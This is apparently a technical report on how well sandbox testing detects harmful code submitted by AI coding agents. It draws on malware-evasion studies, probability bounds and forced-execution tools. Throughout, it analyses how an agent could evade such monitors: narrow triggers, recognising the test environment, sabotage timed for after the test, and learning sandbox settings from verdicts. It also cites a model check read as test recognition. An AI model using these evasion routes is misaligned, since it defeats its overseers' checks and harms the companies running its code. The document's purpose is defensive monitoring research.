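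Training the detectors on paired records of the same program running in two sandboxes helped them ignore some of each sandbox's peculiarities. This training and a more realistic mix of malware together raised detection on real computers from 17% to 22%.

### Malicious packages on npm

Code from an AI agent usually resembles an npm package more than a Windows program, because it tends to be a short script that arrives as readable source. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 6,420 malicious packages, most of them published between 2021 and 2025. They found no evasion in 80.3% of the packages. The others mostly disguised the text of their code or ran it through npm's installation scripts. Only 81 packages, or 1.3%, tried to detect their environment.

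The researchers think attackers rarely bothered with evasion because npm did not scan packages before publication, so simple attacks worked. The trend supports this explanation. The share of packages with any evasion fell from 37.8% in the years up to 2020 to 22.1% in 2024–25, as attackers turned to short, plain code. Evasion became more common between 2016 and 2020 in Windows malware, which has to get past antivirus software. The two studies define evasion differently, so their percentages are not comparable, but together they suggest that attackers hide when something is checking their code. If so, the npm figure may already be out of date, since by September 2026 npm was examining new packages before release.

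Guo and colleagues also tested 11 detection tools, most of which read a package's code without running it. Packages that detect their environment were the hardest of the eight evasive kinds to catch. The tools caught about 39% of them on average according to the paper's results, but its introduction gives 51.7%. With only 81 packages, neither figure is precise. These packages are hard to catch because, as with the four shared signs in Windows programs, a package that looks for a sandbox makes the same system queries as one that adapts itself to the user's machine.

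One tool caught 98.7% of the malicious packages by flagging almost everything, including 6,234 of 7,288 harmless packages. Another used a language model to compare each package with reports of earlier attacks, and it caught at least two-thirds of the malicious packages for every kind of evasion.

Packages with two or three evasion techniques escaped more detection tools than packages with one, but those with four or more were the easiest to catch because heavy disguise itself looks suspicious. An agent hiding a trigger would therefore do better with a single plain condition.

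Counts of environment-dependent code also depend on what the researchers include. In *Unveiling Malicious Logic*, Ryan, Ifti and colleagues (2025) labelled 370 malicious Python packages line by line and found 70 places where a payload ran only on certain operating systems. Attackers do this to reach particular victims and avoid errors on other machines, as well as to escape detection. Whatever the reason, a Linux sandbox will record nothing from a payload that runs only on Windows.

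### Attackers' aims

Most malware authors make money by infecting many computers, so a check that wrongly rejects real victims reduces their income. An agent that means to harm one company loses nothing if its code stays inactive everywhere else, so it can use much narrower conditions.

Targeted attacks are the closer comparison. Maffia and colleagues found evasion in a smaller share of targeted samples than of ordinary malware from 2020, but the targeted samples relied more on timing and spread their checks over more of the run. The researchers suspect that some of the checks confirm that the malware has reached its intended victim. An agent working inside a company may already know exactly what the production machine looks like.

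An agent is also under different pressure than an npm attacker. If a company tests everything its agent submits, simple attacks stop working, so the fact that 80.3% of npm packages used no evasion offers little reassurance about what the agent would do. Code can also adapt to a test through optimisation without anyone intending it, as in Gallego's experiments, and malware statistics don't measure how often that happens.

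### Malware that nobody has found

Every collection consists of malware that somebody recognised. Maffia and colleagues included a yearly sample only if at least ten antivirus products flagged it, and the npm study drew on earlier research collections and public reports. Programs that hid successfully are either missing or mistaken for harmless programs.

Simple algebra shows how much this could matter. Let *p* be the share of known malware that is evasive, and suppose researchers discover an evasive program *r* times as often as a plain one. The true share is then

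*e* = *p* / (*p* + *r*(1 − *p*)).

In the 2020 Windows malware, 40.4% of the known programs are evasive. If researchers find evasive programs half as often as plain ones, the true share is 58%, and if they find them a tenth as often, it is 87%. Only 1.3% of the known malicious npm packages detect their environment, and even if researchers find those a tenth as often as the others, the true share is about 11%. Nobody can measure this difference in detection rates directly, because that would require a list of undiscovered malware. The antivirus records from 2018 reduce the problem, since the company collected them before anyone knew which programs were harmful, but the labels still depended on someone recognising the malware within about a year.

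A company has an advantage here because it holds everything its agent has submitted, so it can pick submissions at random, including ones with clean results, and have people read them closely. Ryan and colleagues needed 75 to 120 minutes to label each Python package, so reading 370 submissions at that level of detail might take 460 to 740 hours. If one submission in a thousand contained sabotage, a random sample of 370 would have only about a 31% chance of including any.

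### The cost of writing a new check

Malware authors copy from one another. All 53 techniques in the Windows study were public knowledge, and at least half of the evasive samples in each group used only one technique. Much of the evasion came from off-the-shelf packing tools rather than from the malware authors. More than 60% of the malware compressed with these tools was evasive, mainly because the tools erased its header from memory. This reuse makes a list of known techniques valuable to defenders, since one entry can expose thousands of programs.

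An AI agent can write a new condition for each submission and fit it to the task with hardly any extra work, instead of copying a known evasion technique. Claude Opus 4.7 did this when it checked whether *d* was 2. No list of evasion techniques includes that check, and it looks like ordinary code in a program that has to read *d* anyway. Searching for known techniques is still worthwhile because it takes seconds and an agent may reproduce tricks from its training data. But a low count would be weak evidence that the agent had not invented its own checks for the job.

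## How much a clean result should change one's mind

A company cannot count the harmful programs that its checks have missed, so it does not know what fraction of its agent's harmful code behaves harmlessly in the sandbox. It can still assume a fraction and calculate how much a clean result should lower its estimate of the probability that a program is harmful.

### From a clean result to a probability

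Let *p* be the share of submissions that are harmful, *m* the chance that the sandbox misses a harmful one, and *f* the chance that it flags a harmless one. Of all submissions, a share *pm* is harmful and passes, and a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) is harmless and passes. The probability that code with a clean result is harmful is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

*P*(harmful | clean) = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

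This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The miss rate *m* has two parts. Suppose a share *h* of harmful code always passes, because it recognises the sandbox or waits until the test is over, and the sandbox catches a share *c* of the rest. Then

*m* = *h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *c*).

Suppose a company's agent makes 10,000 submissions, of which 100, or 1%, are harmful. The sandbox catches 95% of harmful code that does not hide, and it never flags harmless code. If none of the harmful code hides, five harmful programs pass along with the 9,900 harmless ones, so the risk after a clean run is 5 in 9,905, or about 0.05%. If a fifth of it hides, those 20 programs pass, and so do four of the other 80, so the risk is 24 in 9,924, or about 0.24%. If four fifths hide, the risk is 81 in 9,981, or about 0.81%, not much below the 1% risk before the run.

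The effect is easier to apply to other cases when expressed as odds. If there are no false alarms, a clean run multiplies the odds of harm by *m*. The odds fall to a twentieth of their starting value if no harmful code hides, about a quarter if a fifth of it hides, and about four fifths if four fifths of it hides. If a fifth hides, a company that starts with a 10% risk ends with about 2.6%.

False alarms matter much less here. If the sandbox wrongly flagged 10% of harmless code, the 0.24% would rise only to 0.27%. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 99.9% would not help much either. It would lower the 0.24% only to 0.20%, because 20 of the 24 missed programs were hiding, and the better sandbox would still miss them.

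Harmful code that always behaves well in the sandbox leaves the same record there as harmless code. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a general version of this for AI models that can recognise an evaluation. Passing shows only that a model belongs to a group of models that behave alike under that evaluation but may behave differently elsewhere.

### Repeating the same test

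The company might run each program ten times. If a fifth of the harmful programs hide their behavior in the sandbox, the first run misses 24 harmful programs. The second run will probably catch the four that the first missed by chance, and the other eight runs will then catch almost nothing more. The 20 hiding programs pass every time, so a program that passes all ten runs has a 20 in 9,920 chance of being harmful, or about 0.20%.

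Someone who treated the ten runs as independent would multiply the 24% miss rate by itself ten times and arrive at a risk of about six in a billion, which is too low by a factor of more than 300,000.

Reliability engineers met this problem in systems that run two independently written programs and fail only if both programs fail. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 system* credits the explanation to Eckhardt and Lee, who pointed out in 1985 that some inputs are harder to handle than others. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so the other is more likely to fail on it too.

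The same reasoning applies to repeated sandbox runs. Let *θ* be the chance that one run misses a particular harmful program. If the runs are otherwise independent, the chance that two runs both miss a randomly chosen harmful program is the average of *θ*², which equals

(average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*.

In the example, *θ* is 1 for a fifth of the harmful programs and 0.05 for the rest, so its average is 0.24. The chance that two runs both miss a harmful program is the square of that average, 0.058, plus the variance, 0.144, which comes to 0.202. If the first run misses a harmful program, the chance that the second also misses it is therefore 0.202 divided by 0.24, or 84%.

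*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the value of clean tests depends on whether their results are independent. In its example, a company thinks its AI coding assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code in 1% of tasks, independently each time, 1,000 clean tests would reduce the probability of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. If it could recognise every test, the same results would leave the probability at 50%. If one in five misaligned assistants could recognise tests, the probability would never fall below one in six, however many tests the company ran.

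An extra check is more useful when it catches programs that the earlier checks miss. After ten clean runs in the example, a clean result from a different kind of check that catches half of the hiding code would cut the risk from 0.20% to 0.10%. Ten more clean runs in the same sandbox would leave the risk at 0.20%.

### A bound that does not depend on the author

The weak point of this calculation is *h*, which the company had to guess. Another approach is to estimate how well code could distinguish the sandbox from production. That limits how differently any code can behave in the two environments, whoever wrote it.

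The measure of difference is the total variation distance. For two probability distributions *P* and *Q*, it is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any one event:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = max<sub>*A*</sub> |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)| = ½ Σ<sub>*x*</sub> |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|.

The distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never produce the same outcome. *Mixing Times, Strong Stationary Times, and Coupling* (Valiant and Wootters, 2025) gives the example of a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, which are 0.1 apart.

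Now let *P* describe everything the code can observe during a test run, including its inputs, the files it reads, the time and the replies from the network. Let *Q* describe the same things in production. For any program,

chance of harm in production ≤ chance of harm in the test + TV(*P*, *Q*).

The proof treats any random numbers the program generates as part of its observations, since it generates them the same way in the test and in production. Its actions then depend only on what it observes. Let *A* be the set of observations that lead it to act harmfully. It acts harmfully with probability *P*(*A*) in the test and *Q*(*A*) in production, and these differ by at most TV(*P*, *Q*), which is defined as the largest such difference for any event. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) includes the version for harm measured on a scale from 0 to 1, where TV(*P*, *Q*) also limits the difference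 in average harm.

The bound covers every cue and trigger, including ones that nobody has thought of. The program cannot exceed it through further calculation, because processing two sets of observations in the same way never makes them easier to tell apart. No bound of this kind can be tighter, because a program that acts harmfully on exactly those observations that are more likely in production reaches it.

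In practice the distance can be very large. Malware that used Miramirkhani and colleagues' decision trees as its trigger would have attacked 90% of the real computers in their test but 4% of the sandboxes. Sampling error aside, the distance was therefore at least 0.86, and a bound that adds 0.86 to the measured risk offers hardly any protection.

A detector of this kind shows only a minimum for the distance, but the monitor needs a maximum. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) estimates the distance between test tasks and real tasks by sorting both into categories chosen in advance and comparing how often each category occurs. This method misses differences within a category. If the monitor sorted machines by memory size, a sandbox and a production server could look identical despite having different names, which code can read. *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics*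 (2026), which uses the same kind of bound to audit AI models, requires a justification for the distance and warns against setting an unknown distance to zero for convenience.

The monitor also has to detect harm when it happens, because the bound is calculated from the true chance of harm in the test. *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) tests methods for approving an AI agent's changes when the audit covers only immediate effects. In one scenario, the agent replaces a schedule with one that meets its deadlines during the audit but can later break rules about rest periods that the audit did not show. If the evidence fits both a safe and a harmful change, the paper's method returns "cannot determine".

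### Programs that ask questions

A real script makes its observations in steps. It opens a file, reads the contents and uses them to select what to check next, so what it observes depends partly on its earlier requests. Any measure of the distance between sandbox and production therefore has to allow for the sequence of requests that best tells the two apart.

Lanzenberger and Maurer, in *Coupling of Random Systems*, study this problem in cryptography, where the question is how well anyone can tell two systems apart by interacting with them. They record each interaction as a transcript, the full list of requests and replies. The distance between two systems *S* and *T* is then

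*D*(*S*, *T*) = max<sub>*e*</sub> TV(transcript of *S* with *e*, transcript of *T* with *e*),

where *e* ranges over every possible strategy for making requests. If *S* is the sandbox and *T* is production, the submitted code is one such strategy. The earlier proof works unchanged, with *A* as the set of transcripts in which the code acts harmfully and *D* in place of TV(*P*, *Q*).

Lanzenberger and Maurer's main theorem gives *D* a simpler meaning. If each system's replies to every possible series of requests are fixed in advance, the two systems' replies can be paired so that they are identical with probability 1 − *D*. In those cases, no strategy can tell the systems apart, even if it adapts its requests as it goes.

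Small differences can add up over a long interaction. A lemma in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that the distance over two steps is at most the distance at the first step plus the largest possible distance at the second. If each sandbox reply is within 0.001 of its production counterpart, whatever came before, 200 replies can differ by at most 0.2. A script may make thousands of system calls, so the bound is useful only if nearly all the replies have exactly the same distribution in the sandbox and production.

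### Production runs that outlast the test

Lanzenberger and Maurer compare systems that answer the same requests, but a sandbox that shuts down after five minutes answers nothing in the sixth. The bound then needs another term. Let *D<sub>t</sub>* be the distance over the first *t* minutes, the length of the test, and let *L* be the chance that the code's first harmful act in production comes later than that. Then

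chance of harm in production ≤ chance of harm in the test + *D<sub>t</sub>* + *L*.

This follows because harm in production starts either within the first *t* minutes, where the earlier bound applies, or afterwards. The test places no limit on *L*. For a program that runs for months, *L* could be close to 1 even if the sandbox matches production perfectly for the first five minutes.

Restarting the program every night, as with the backup script, avoids one long run, but the program can still use the date to distinguish the test from production. If the test always uses today's date and the production run is next month, they have no dates in common, so the distance between them is 1 and the bound is useless. The monitor can make the dates overlap by setting the sandbox's clock to days when the script will run in production.

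The bound also covers only a single run. If the chance of harm is at most 0.1% each night, it could be as high as 36.5% over a year. Kovařík and colleagues calculate how a strategic AI would exploit this, assuming that it cannot distinguish tests from real use. In their example, a company tests its coding assistant 1,000 times, rejects it if it writes any insecure program, and otherwise uses it 10,000 times. A misaligned assistant that gains only from insecure code in real use does best by writing it in about one task in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing every test, after which it produces about ten insecure programs. The distance here is zero, and the remaining harm comes from real use being ten times as long as the test.

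### A cue that is rare in tests

Suppose the sandbox and production differ only in how often a cue appears. It is present in 1% of test runs and 30% of production runs, so the total variation distance between the two is 0.29. Code that does harm whenever it sees the cue does so in 1% of test runs and 30% of production runs, which is the largest gap the bound allows.

A single clean run says almost nothing about such code, since it passes 99% of the time. The chance that *n* independent tests all miss the cue is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 299. The monitor therefore needs about 300 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the payload start. For a cue that appears in a share *ε* of tests, Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives the general rule that

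*n* = ln(1/*η*) / *ε*

tests are enough to reduce the chance of a miss to *η*. If the cue appeared in tests as often as in production, nine would do.

At five minutes each, 300 tests take 25 hours of sandbox time, which is practical for an important program. Testing for the customer number that turned up in one test database in 200,000 would take about 600,000 tests, or nearly six years. Random testing is wasteful when the monitor can list the possible values. If a trigger is set for one day of the year, it takes about 1,100 tests on random dates to have a 95% chance of detecting it, but testing each of the 365 dates once is certain to include it.

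The tests must be independent with respect to the cue the code responds to. If the cue is a feature of the sandbox image, 300 runs from the same image will all have it or all lack it, so they count as one test.

The author can also make the payload run less often. Suppose it needs both the cue and a second, unrelated condition that holds in one run in thirty, in the test and in production alike. The code then does harm in 1% of production runs but in only one test in 3,000, so the monitor needs about 9,000 tests. In general, if nothing the code can observe is more than *R* times as likely in production as in the test, harm is at most *R* times as likely in production as in the test. Here *R* is 30, so a low enough measured risk can still be reassuring.

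If the cue never appears in tests, there is no such *R*, and no number of tests will catch the code this way. Srivastava proves a limit on any attempt to estimate the production risk from randomly chosen tests. Suppose the code is either harmless or does harm whenever a cue found in a share *δ* of production runs is present. Whatever method the tester uses, its average error in at least one of these two cases will be no smaller than

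(*δ*/4)(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *δ* at 30% and *ε* at 1%, this minimum is 2.7 percentage points after 100 tests and keeps shrinking with more tests. With *ε* at zero, it stays at 7.5 points regardless of the number of tests.

A better judge does not change this. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) considers any method that guesses from *N* test results whether a system is clean or has been tampered with. The method's chance of flagging the tampered system can exceed its chance of flagging the clean one by at most *N* times the distance between the two systems' behaviour in a single test. For the 1% cue and ten tests, the limit is ten percentage points, whether the judge is a simple rule or the most capable AI model.

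Srivastava also considers testers who choose each test in light of earlier results. If the trigger is scattered over the possible inputs as if at random, adapting in this way gives them no advantage. All these limits assume that the tester sees only the code's behaviour. A monitor that can read the submitted code may find the condition and create the cue.

Kovařík and colleagues analyse an AI that sometimes sees conclusive evidence of whether it is in a test or in real use, and otherwise sees nothing informative. If such evidence is common in real use, its absence suggests a test, and the AI may do best by behaving well until the evidence appears. Running more tests then makes no difference. If the evidence is instead common in tests and rare in real use, its absence suggests real use, so the AI may misbehave when it sees no such evidence. In that case, a test without the usual evidence can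 catch it.

### What repeated verdicts reveal

The calculations so far are for code that is fixed before the test. An agent that can revise and resubmit its code learns something from every verdict. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, which may be enough to identify a sandbox setting.

The same problem arises in statistics when researchers analyse the same data repeatedly and let each result guide the next analysis. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) is an early work on how to keep the later results reliable. According to Smith's *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017), the main lesson is that limiting the information revealed by earlier analyses limits the bias in later ones.

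Gallego applies this to programs that an AI revises after each test. Suppose the harness tests every version on the same *N* cases and reports back a total of *k* bits, where one yes-or-no answer is one bit. Let *B* be the difference between the highest and lowest possible score on a case. Then, with probability at least 1 − *β*, no version's average score on the tests exceeds its true average by more than

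*r* = *B* √{[(*k* + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/*β*)] / (2*N*)}.

For large *k*, this margin grows with the square root of *k*/*N*, so quadrupling the feedback doubles it and quadrupling the number of test cases halves it.

The proof counts the programs that the author could have submitted. With *k* bits of feedback there are at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible histories of answers, and the author's next submission depends only on the history so far. Including the starting program, this gives at most 2<sup>*k*+1</sup> programs, all determined before anyone draws the test cases. For each program, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its average on *N* random cases is too high by more than *r*. Adding up these chances for all the programs gives at most *β*.

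The bound applies to a sandboxed check if a program scores 1 on each test case where it does no harm and 0 otherwise, which makes *B* = 1. With 1,000 test cases and 95% confidence, the margin is about 7 percentage points after ten yes-or-no verdicts and 19 after a hundred.

Gallego's own searches used too few configurations for the guarantee to be useful. Even with only one bit of feedback per round, ten rounds on three configurations would give a margin of 1.33 times the full range of scores, which certifies nothing. Reducing the margin to a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations. The real harness reported detailed speeds, which Gallego counts as 1,920 bits, and that raises the requirement to about 67,000 configurations.

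Several assumptions lie behind these figures:

- The test cases are independent random draws from the population of cases that matters, which for a monitor means production.
- The author knows nothing about the cases that were drawn except through the feedback.
- The count *k* includes everything the author can learn, such as error messages and running times as well as the verdict.
- Scores have a fixed maximum and minimum.

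The bound needs no assumption about the author's skill or intentions, but the first condition is hard to meet. Gallego's three configurations were a fixed set, so a program could recognise each one exactly, and the formula does not limit how far its score could rise. A thousand made-up customers in a single sandbox image count as only one case for a trigger based on the machine's name, although they count as a thousand for a trigger based on customer numbers. If the test cases come from a different population than production, the monitor has to add the total variation distance between the two populations to the margin.

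A monitor that accepts only code passing every test also needs less than a square-root margin. A program that does harm in a share *q* of cases passes *N* independent tests with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>. For a single submission and 1,000 tests, a clean result limits *q* to about 0.3% with 95% confidence. If the agent has ten attempts, sees only the verdicts and stops at the first pass, each program can depend only on the number of earlier rejections. That leaves ten possible programs to count, and the limit rises to about 0.53%. With 1,920 bits of detailed feedback, the same argument limits *q* only to about 74%, which is practically useless. A monitor can therefore allow a few resubmissions fairly safely if it doesn't reveal the details of its tests.

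Gallego also proves that the square-root growth does occur, with an example in which an author learns only which of two programs scored higher. Suppose 48 test cases fall at random into 12 equally common kinds. The author groups the kinds into six pairs and, for each pair, submits a program that does well on one kind and badly on the other. The author compares its score with a neutral program's to learn which kind is more common in the sample. After six comparisons, the author writes a program that favours the more common kind in every pair. Its true average is no better than the neutral program's, but in Gallego's simulation its measured score was 14 points higher on a scale of 100.

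Drawing the settings from a very large set makes this harder, because a program has room to list only a few of them. Gallego proves that programs that recognise individual values gain little if no single value is likely, but this protection fails against programs that sort values into ranges. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely values, sorting into ranges inflated the score more than forty times as much as recognising individual values did.

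Using new test cases for every submission solves the problem, because what the author learned about the old ones no longer helps. *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* requires this for its guarantee and rules out trying several candidates on one batch and reporting the best. A monitor's new cases have to vary the features the code could use as cues. If only the customer records change while the machine's name and settings stay the same, the agent can still use what earlier verdicts revealed about the machine.

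## Exposing hidden behaviour by comparing runs and forcing branches

A monitor controls the sandbox and usually has the code, so it doesn't have to keep repeating a test until the trigger fires by chance. It can change the environment between runs and compare what the program does, or force the program into a branch whose condition does not hold. Malware analysts have used both methods for almost two decades, mostly on Windows programs, and newer tools apply them to short Python scripts like those an AI agent writes.

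### Comparing runs of the same code

The monitor runs the same code in several environments, compares the records, removes differences with ordinary causes and investigates the rest. Removing the ordinary differences is most of the work. Suppose the backup script makes its extra upload of the customer database only on machines with plenty of memory. The record from a large-memory machine then contains one network address that the record from a small-memory machine lacks. But the records also differ in their archive names, which include the time, their temporary file names, which are random, and their user names.

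For *Detecting Environment-Sensitive Malware* (2011), Lindorfer, Kolbitsch and Milani Comparetti ran 1,686 malware samples three times in each of four sandboxes. About a quarter of the samples differed in at least one lasting change between runs in the same sandbox. A rule that treated any such difference between sandboxes as evasion would have flagged 58.7% of the samples.

The tool Disarm records only network activity and actions that leave a lasting change, such as creating a file. It ignores changes that harmless programs like Notepad also cause, replaces user names with a general label, and recognises file names that change on every run. A slow sandbox produces a shorter record, so Disarm normally cuts the longer record to the same length. But it compares the full records if the program stopped early or did very little, because evasive malware often behaves this way.

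The distance between two records *a* and *b* is the share of all their actions that appear in only one of them:

*J*(*a*, *b*) = 1 − |*a* ∩ *b*| / |*a* ∪ *b*|.

Let *D*(*i*, *j*) be the largest distance between any run in sandbox *i* and any run in sandbox *j*, so that *D*(*i*, *i*) measures how much a program varies within one sandbox. Disarm's score is

*E* = max<sub>*i*≠*j*</sub> [*D*(*i*, *j*) − max(*D*(*i*, *i*), *D*(*j*, *j*))],

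and it flags any program that scores above 0.4.

The researchers had inspected 185 other samples by hand and found 43 that behaved differently in at least one sandbox. Disarm flagged all 43 and raised one false alarm. Its 99.5% accuracy is optimistic because the researchers picked the threshold that worked best on those samples. Disarm flagged 431 of the 1,686 samples (25.6%), but nobody knows how many of those flags were correct.

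A difference in behaviour can also have causes other than evasion. Of the 43 samples, 23 evaded one of the two monitoring tools, and the other 20 depended on the installation in some other way. Ten of those 20 needed Microsoft's .NET software, and four failed on German Windows because they contained English folder names. A monitor of AI-written code will find many such cases and should still follow them up, because code that fails in the sandbox goes untested.

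Another way to remove ordinary variation is to give the program the same inputs each time. In *Efficient Detection of Split Personalities in Malware* (2010), Balzarotti, Cova and colleagues ran a program on a reference machine and recorded the data the operating system returned to it, including file contents, clock readings and network data. Then they ran the program again in the analysis sandbox and answered its requests from the recording. A program that still behaved differently had probably reacted to something the recording did not cover, such as a quirk of the imitated processor.

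A test on ten malware samples with no known checks for virtual machines showed why this was necessary. Five behaved differently in the two environments when the researchers simply ran each one twice, but none did with the recorded inputs. The method flagged all ten samples in a second group, packed with tools that detect the sandbox's emulator or fail in it. It also flagged six versions of a bot, each with a different check added by the researchers. The tests were small, and the prototype could not follow a program that started other programs.

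When a program checks its environment during replay, for example by looking for a file that exists only in sandboxes, it gets the result recorded on the reference machine and behaves as it did there. The check therefore produces no difference for the monitor to find. It also doesn't hide the payload, provided the payload ran on the reference machine.

### Thresholds that miss a small payload

Malware that recognises every environment being compared can escape detection, so *BareCloud* (Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel, 2014) used a physical computer with no monitoring tools as the reference. It compared the computer's disk before and after each run and captured the network traffic from outside. It also ran the same sample in three sandboxes, each based on a different kind of virtualization or emulation.

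BareCloud compares records level by level. It first checks whether both contain file activity and network activity, then whether the files and addresses match, and then whether the program did the same things to them. Two records with hundreds of matching files can still count as very different if only one contains network activity.

In a test on 111 evasive and 119 non-evasive samples, the strictest useful threshold raised no false alarms but caught only 40.2% of the evasive samples. A looser threshold caught more than half, and over 98% of its alarms were correct. With Disarm's distance measure and a single run per environment, at most 88.5% of alarms were correct at any threshold.

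Kirat and colleagues then applied the strict threshold to 110,005 recent samples and flagged 5,835. Of these, 2,530 made lasting changes on the physical computer but not in any of the three sandboxes. If the threshold missed as large a share of evasive samples as it had in the smaller test, it missed more of them than it caught.

These scores work well for malware that shuts down when it recognises a sandbox, but badly for a program that does its job and adds one harmful action. Suppose the backup script normally records a new archive, a log entry and a connection to the storage account, and the hidden upload adds a fourth item. The distance between the two records is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25, well below Disarm's threshold. BareCloud would rate them as even more similar because they match at nearly every level.

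A company that checks one script against a description of its task can look at every difference that remains after it removes the ordinary ones, so it does not need a threshold. If the script should contact only one address, few differences will remain.

### Cues that every environment shares

Comparing runs exposes a trigger only if the trigger's condition holds in one environment and fails in another. Disarm's four sandboxes all ran inside the same emulator and had similar internet connections. Malware that recognised the emulator or the connection would have hidden its malicious behaviour in all four and received a score near zero. Balzarotti and colleagues had the same problem because their reference machine was itself a virtual machine. BareCloud's physical computer removed the cues that come from virtualization, but it still had no user at the keyboard and only limited internet access.

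All of BareCloud's environments also had the same date. Kirat and colleagues started the runs together so that remote servers would be in the same state for each run. This removes a source of ordinary variation, but a script waiting for its third day then does nothing in any of the four environments.

Deliberately varying the conditions is therefore more useful than adding more sandboxes. The monitor could give the backup script a later date in one run, different customers in another and a full storage account in a third. Changing one condition at a time also helps to explain any difference in behaviour. Two of Disarm's sandboxes had the same Windows installation but different monitoring tools, and 252 samples behaved differently between them, probably because of the monitoring.

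Lindorfer and colleagues point out that malware could also lower its score by behaving randomly, because Disarm subtracts the variation between runs in the same sandbox. Randomness is hard to justify in most scripts. If a backup script contacts different addresses on identical runs, a monitor should reject it without checking whether it also behaves differently across environments.

### Taking both branches

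Comparing runs works only if the monitor guesses which feature to vary. Path exploration finds the feature by tracking which inputs the program uses to choose between branches. *Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) describes an early tool of this kind for Windows malware.

Suppose the backup script's test account holds one archive, made yesterday. The script reads today's date and the archive's creation time, and the tool labels both values. It tracks the labels through the subtraction that gives the archive's age. When the script compares that age with 30 days, the tool detects that a labelled value is about to decide a branch and saves a copy of the program's memory.

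The script keeps the archive and finishes. The tool then restores the saved copy, changes the date so that the archive is 31 days old, and lets the script continue into the deletion branch. The monitor then has a record of what that branch does and the condition that leads to it. The record shows whether the branch deletes every archive or sends the customer database somewhere.

The tool also has to update everything the program has already worked out from the date. If the script has put today's date in the new archive's name, the name must change too. Any value the tool chooses must fit the program's earlier decisions. If the program has established that a whole number is above 0, and the other branch requires it to be below 2, the tool has to choose 1.

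Moser and colleagues tested 308 malware samples, of which 172 used a labelled input to choose a branch. In 151 of those, exploring the alternatives increased the amount of code that ran by more than 10%, and in 43 the amount more than tripled. In the Blaster worm, the tool found an attack that starts only on certain dates from mid-August and reported the dates. Some of the extra code was uninteresting. For example, many samples check whether another copy is already running, and the alternative branch just exits.

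Sometimes a tool cannot work out which input would trigger a branch. If the program compares a hash of the input with a stored value, for example, the tool cannot work backwards from that value to the input. Forced execution avoids this problem by making the program take the branch anyway. This reveals the code's behaviour after the branch, but not which input would satisfy the condition, or whether any input would.

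*PyFEX* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies forced execution to Python. Its modified Python interpreter copies the running script at each condition. The original takes the branch that the real values call for, and the copy takes the other one. The tool also does this for code that the script decrypts or downloads while running, and it works on compiled Python programs whose source is missing.

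### States that could never occur

Forcing a branch can put a program into a state that no real run would reach. In the backup test, the only archive is one day old. If the tool forces the deletion branch without changing the archive's age, the record shows the script deleting yesterday's backup, which looks like a serious fault but would never happen without the forcing.

A monitor that treated every forced result as a finding would reject a lot of good code. It could instead use forced execution to find branches worth a closer look, then search for a real input that reaches them. An archive dated forty days ago, for example, reaches the deletion branch. Failing to find such an input does not show that a branch is safe, because its trigger may depend on a value that only the code's author knows.

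Impossible states also cause crashes. If the test account is empty, forcing the script into the loop that goes through the list of archives makes it examine an archive that does not exist. A normal program would stop there, and any later behaviour would stay hidden. Moser and colleagues had the same problem when their tool changed an empty memory address to an arbitrary one, which the program then tried to read.

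PyFEX replaces the missing value with an artificial object that accepts any operation and records where it came from. The script can then "delete" this object, and the record shows that the script deleted something from the storage account's list. The monitor learns which account the script would delete from, but not which archive it would delete.

Forcing branches also gets a program past servers that have disappeared. In the PyFEX study, only 29 of the control servers that the malware samples tried to contact still answered. Samples that ordinarily stopped at a failed connection continued to later steps, such as changing the settings that load when a user opens a command window.

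### The growth in the number of paths

Twenty yes-or-no conditions in a row allow 2<sup>20</sup> paths, or about a million. Moser and colleagues gave each sample 100 seconds, and 42% still had unexplored paths when the time ran out. The code's author can add conditions just to use up the tool's time limit, although a backup script with thousands of them would be suspicious.

PyFEX limits the number of processes by merging two copies of a program where their branches rejoin. It started an average of 44 processes for each malicious package in the researchers' set. A simulation without merging averaged 955, even after the researchers left out 73 packages that would have needed more than 100,000. One package, disguised as a calculator, had 10,405 conditions in a single function, and PyFEX never used more than three processes at once to explore it.

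Merging means that some combinations of branches may never run. Suppose one condition in the backup script decides which file to upload and a later one decides where to send it. The script sends the customer database to an outside address only if both conditions go a particular way. After the first merge, the surviving copy continues with one file. PyFEX keeps the alternative but tries it mainly when the preferred value causes an error. Exploring every combination of the two conditions would take only four paths, so a monitor can do this for the few conditions that affect what leaves the company.

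### PyFEX and an ordinary sandbox

To test PyFEX, the researchers gave its records to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, which classified each package as malicious or harmless. They used 2,961 malicious Python packages and an equal number of popular harmless ones. The combination caught 99.9% of the malicious packages, and 99.1% of the packages it flagged were malicious.

For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-5 the records that OpenSSF's Package Analysis collects in an ordinary sandbox. It caught 45.2% of the malicious packages, and only half of its alarms were correct. The test had equal numbers of malicious and harmless packages, so its accuracy of about 50% was no better than chance. When they added the information that Package Analysis gets from reading the code, GPT-5 caught 83.8% of the malicious packages, and 93.6% of its alarms were correct.

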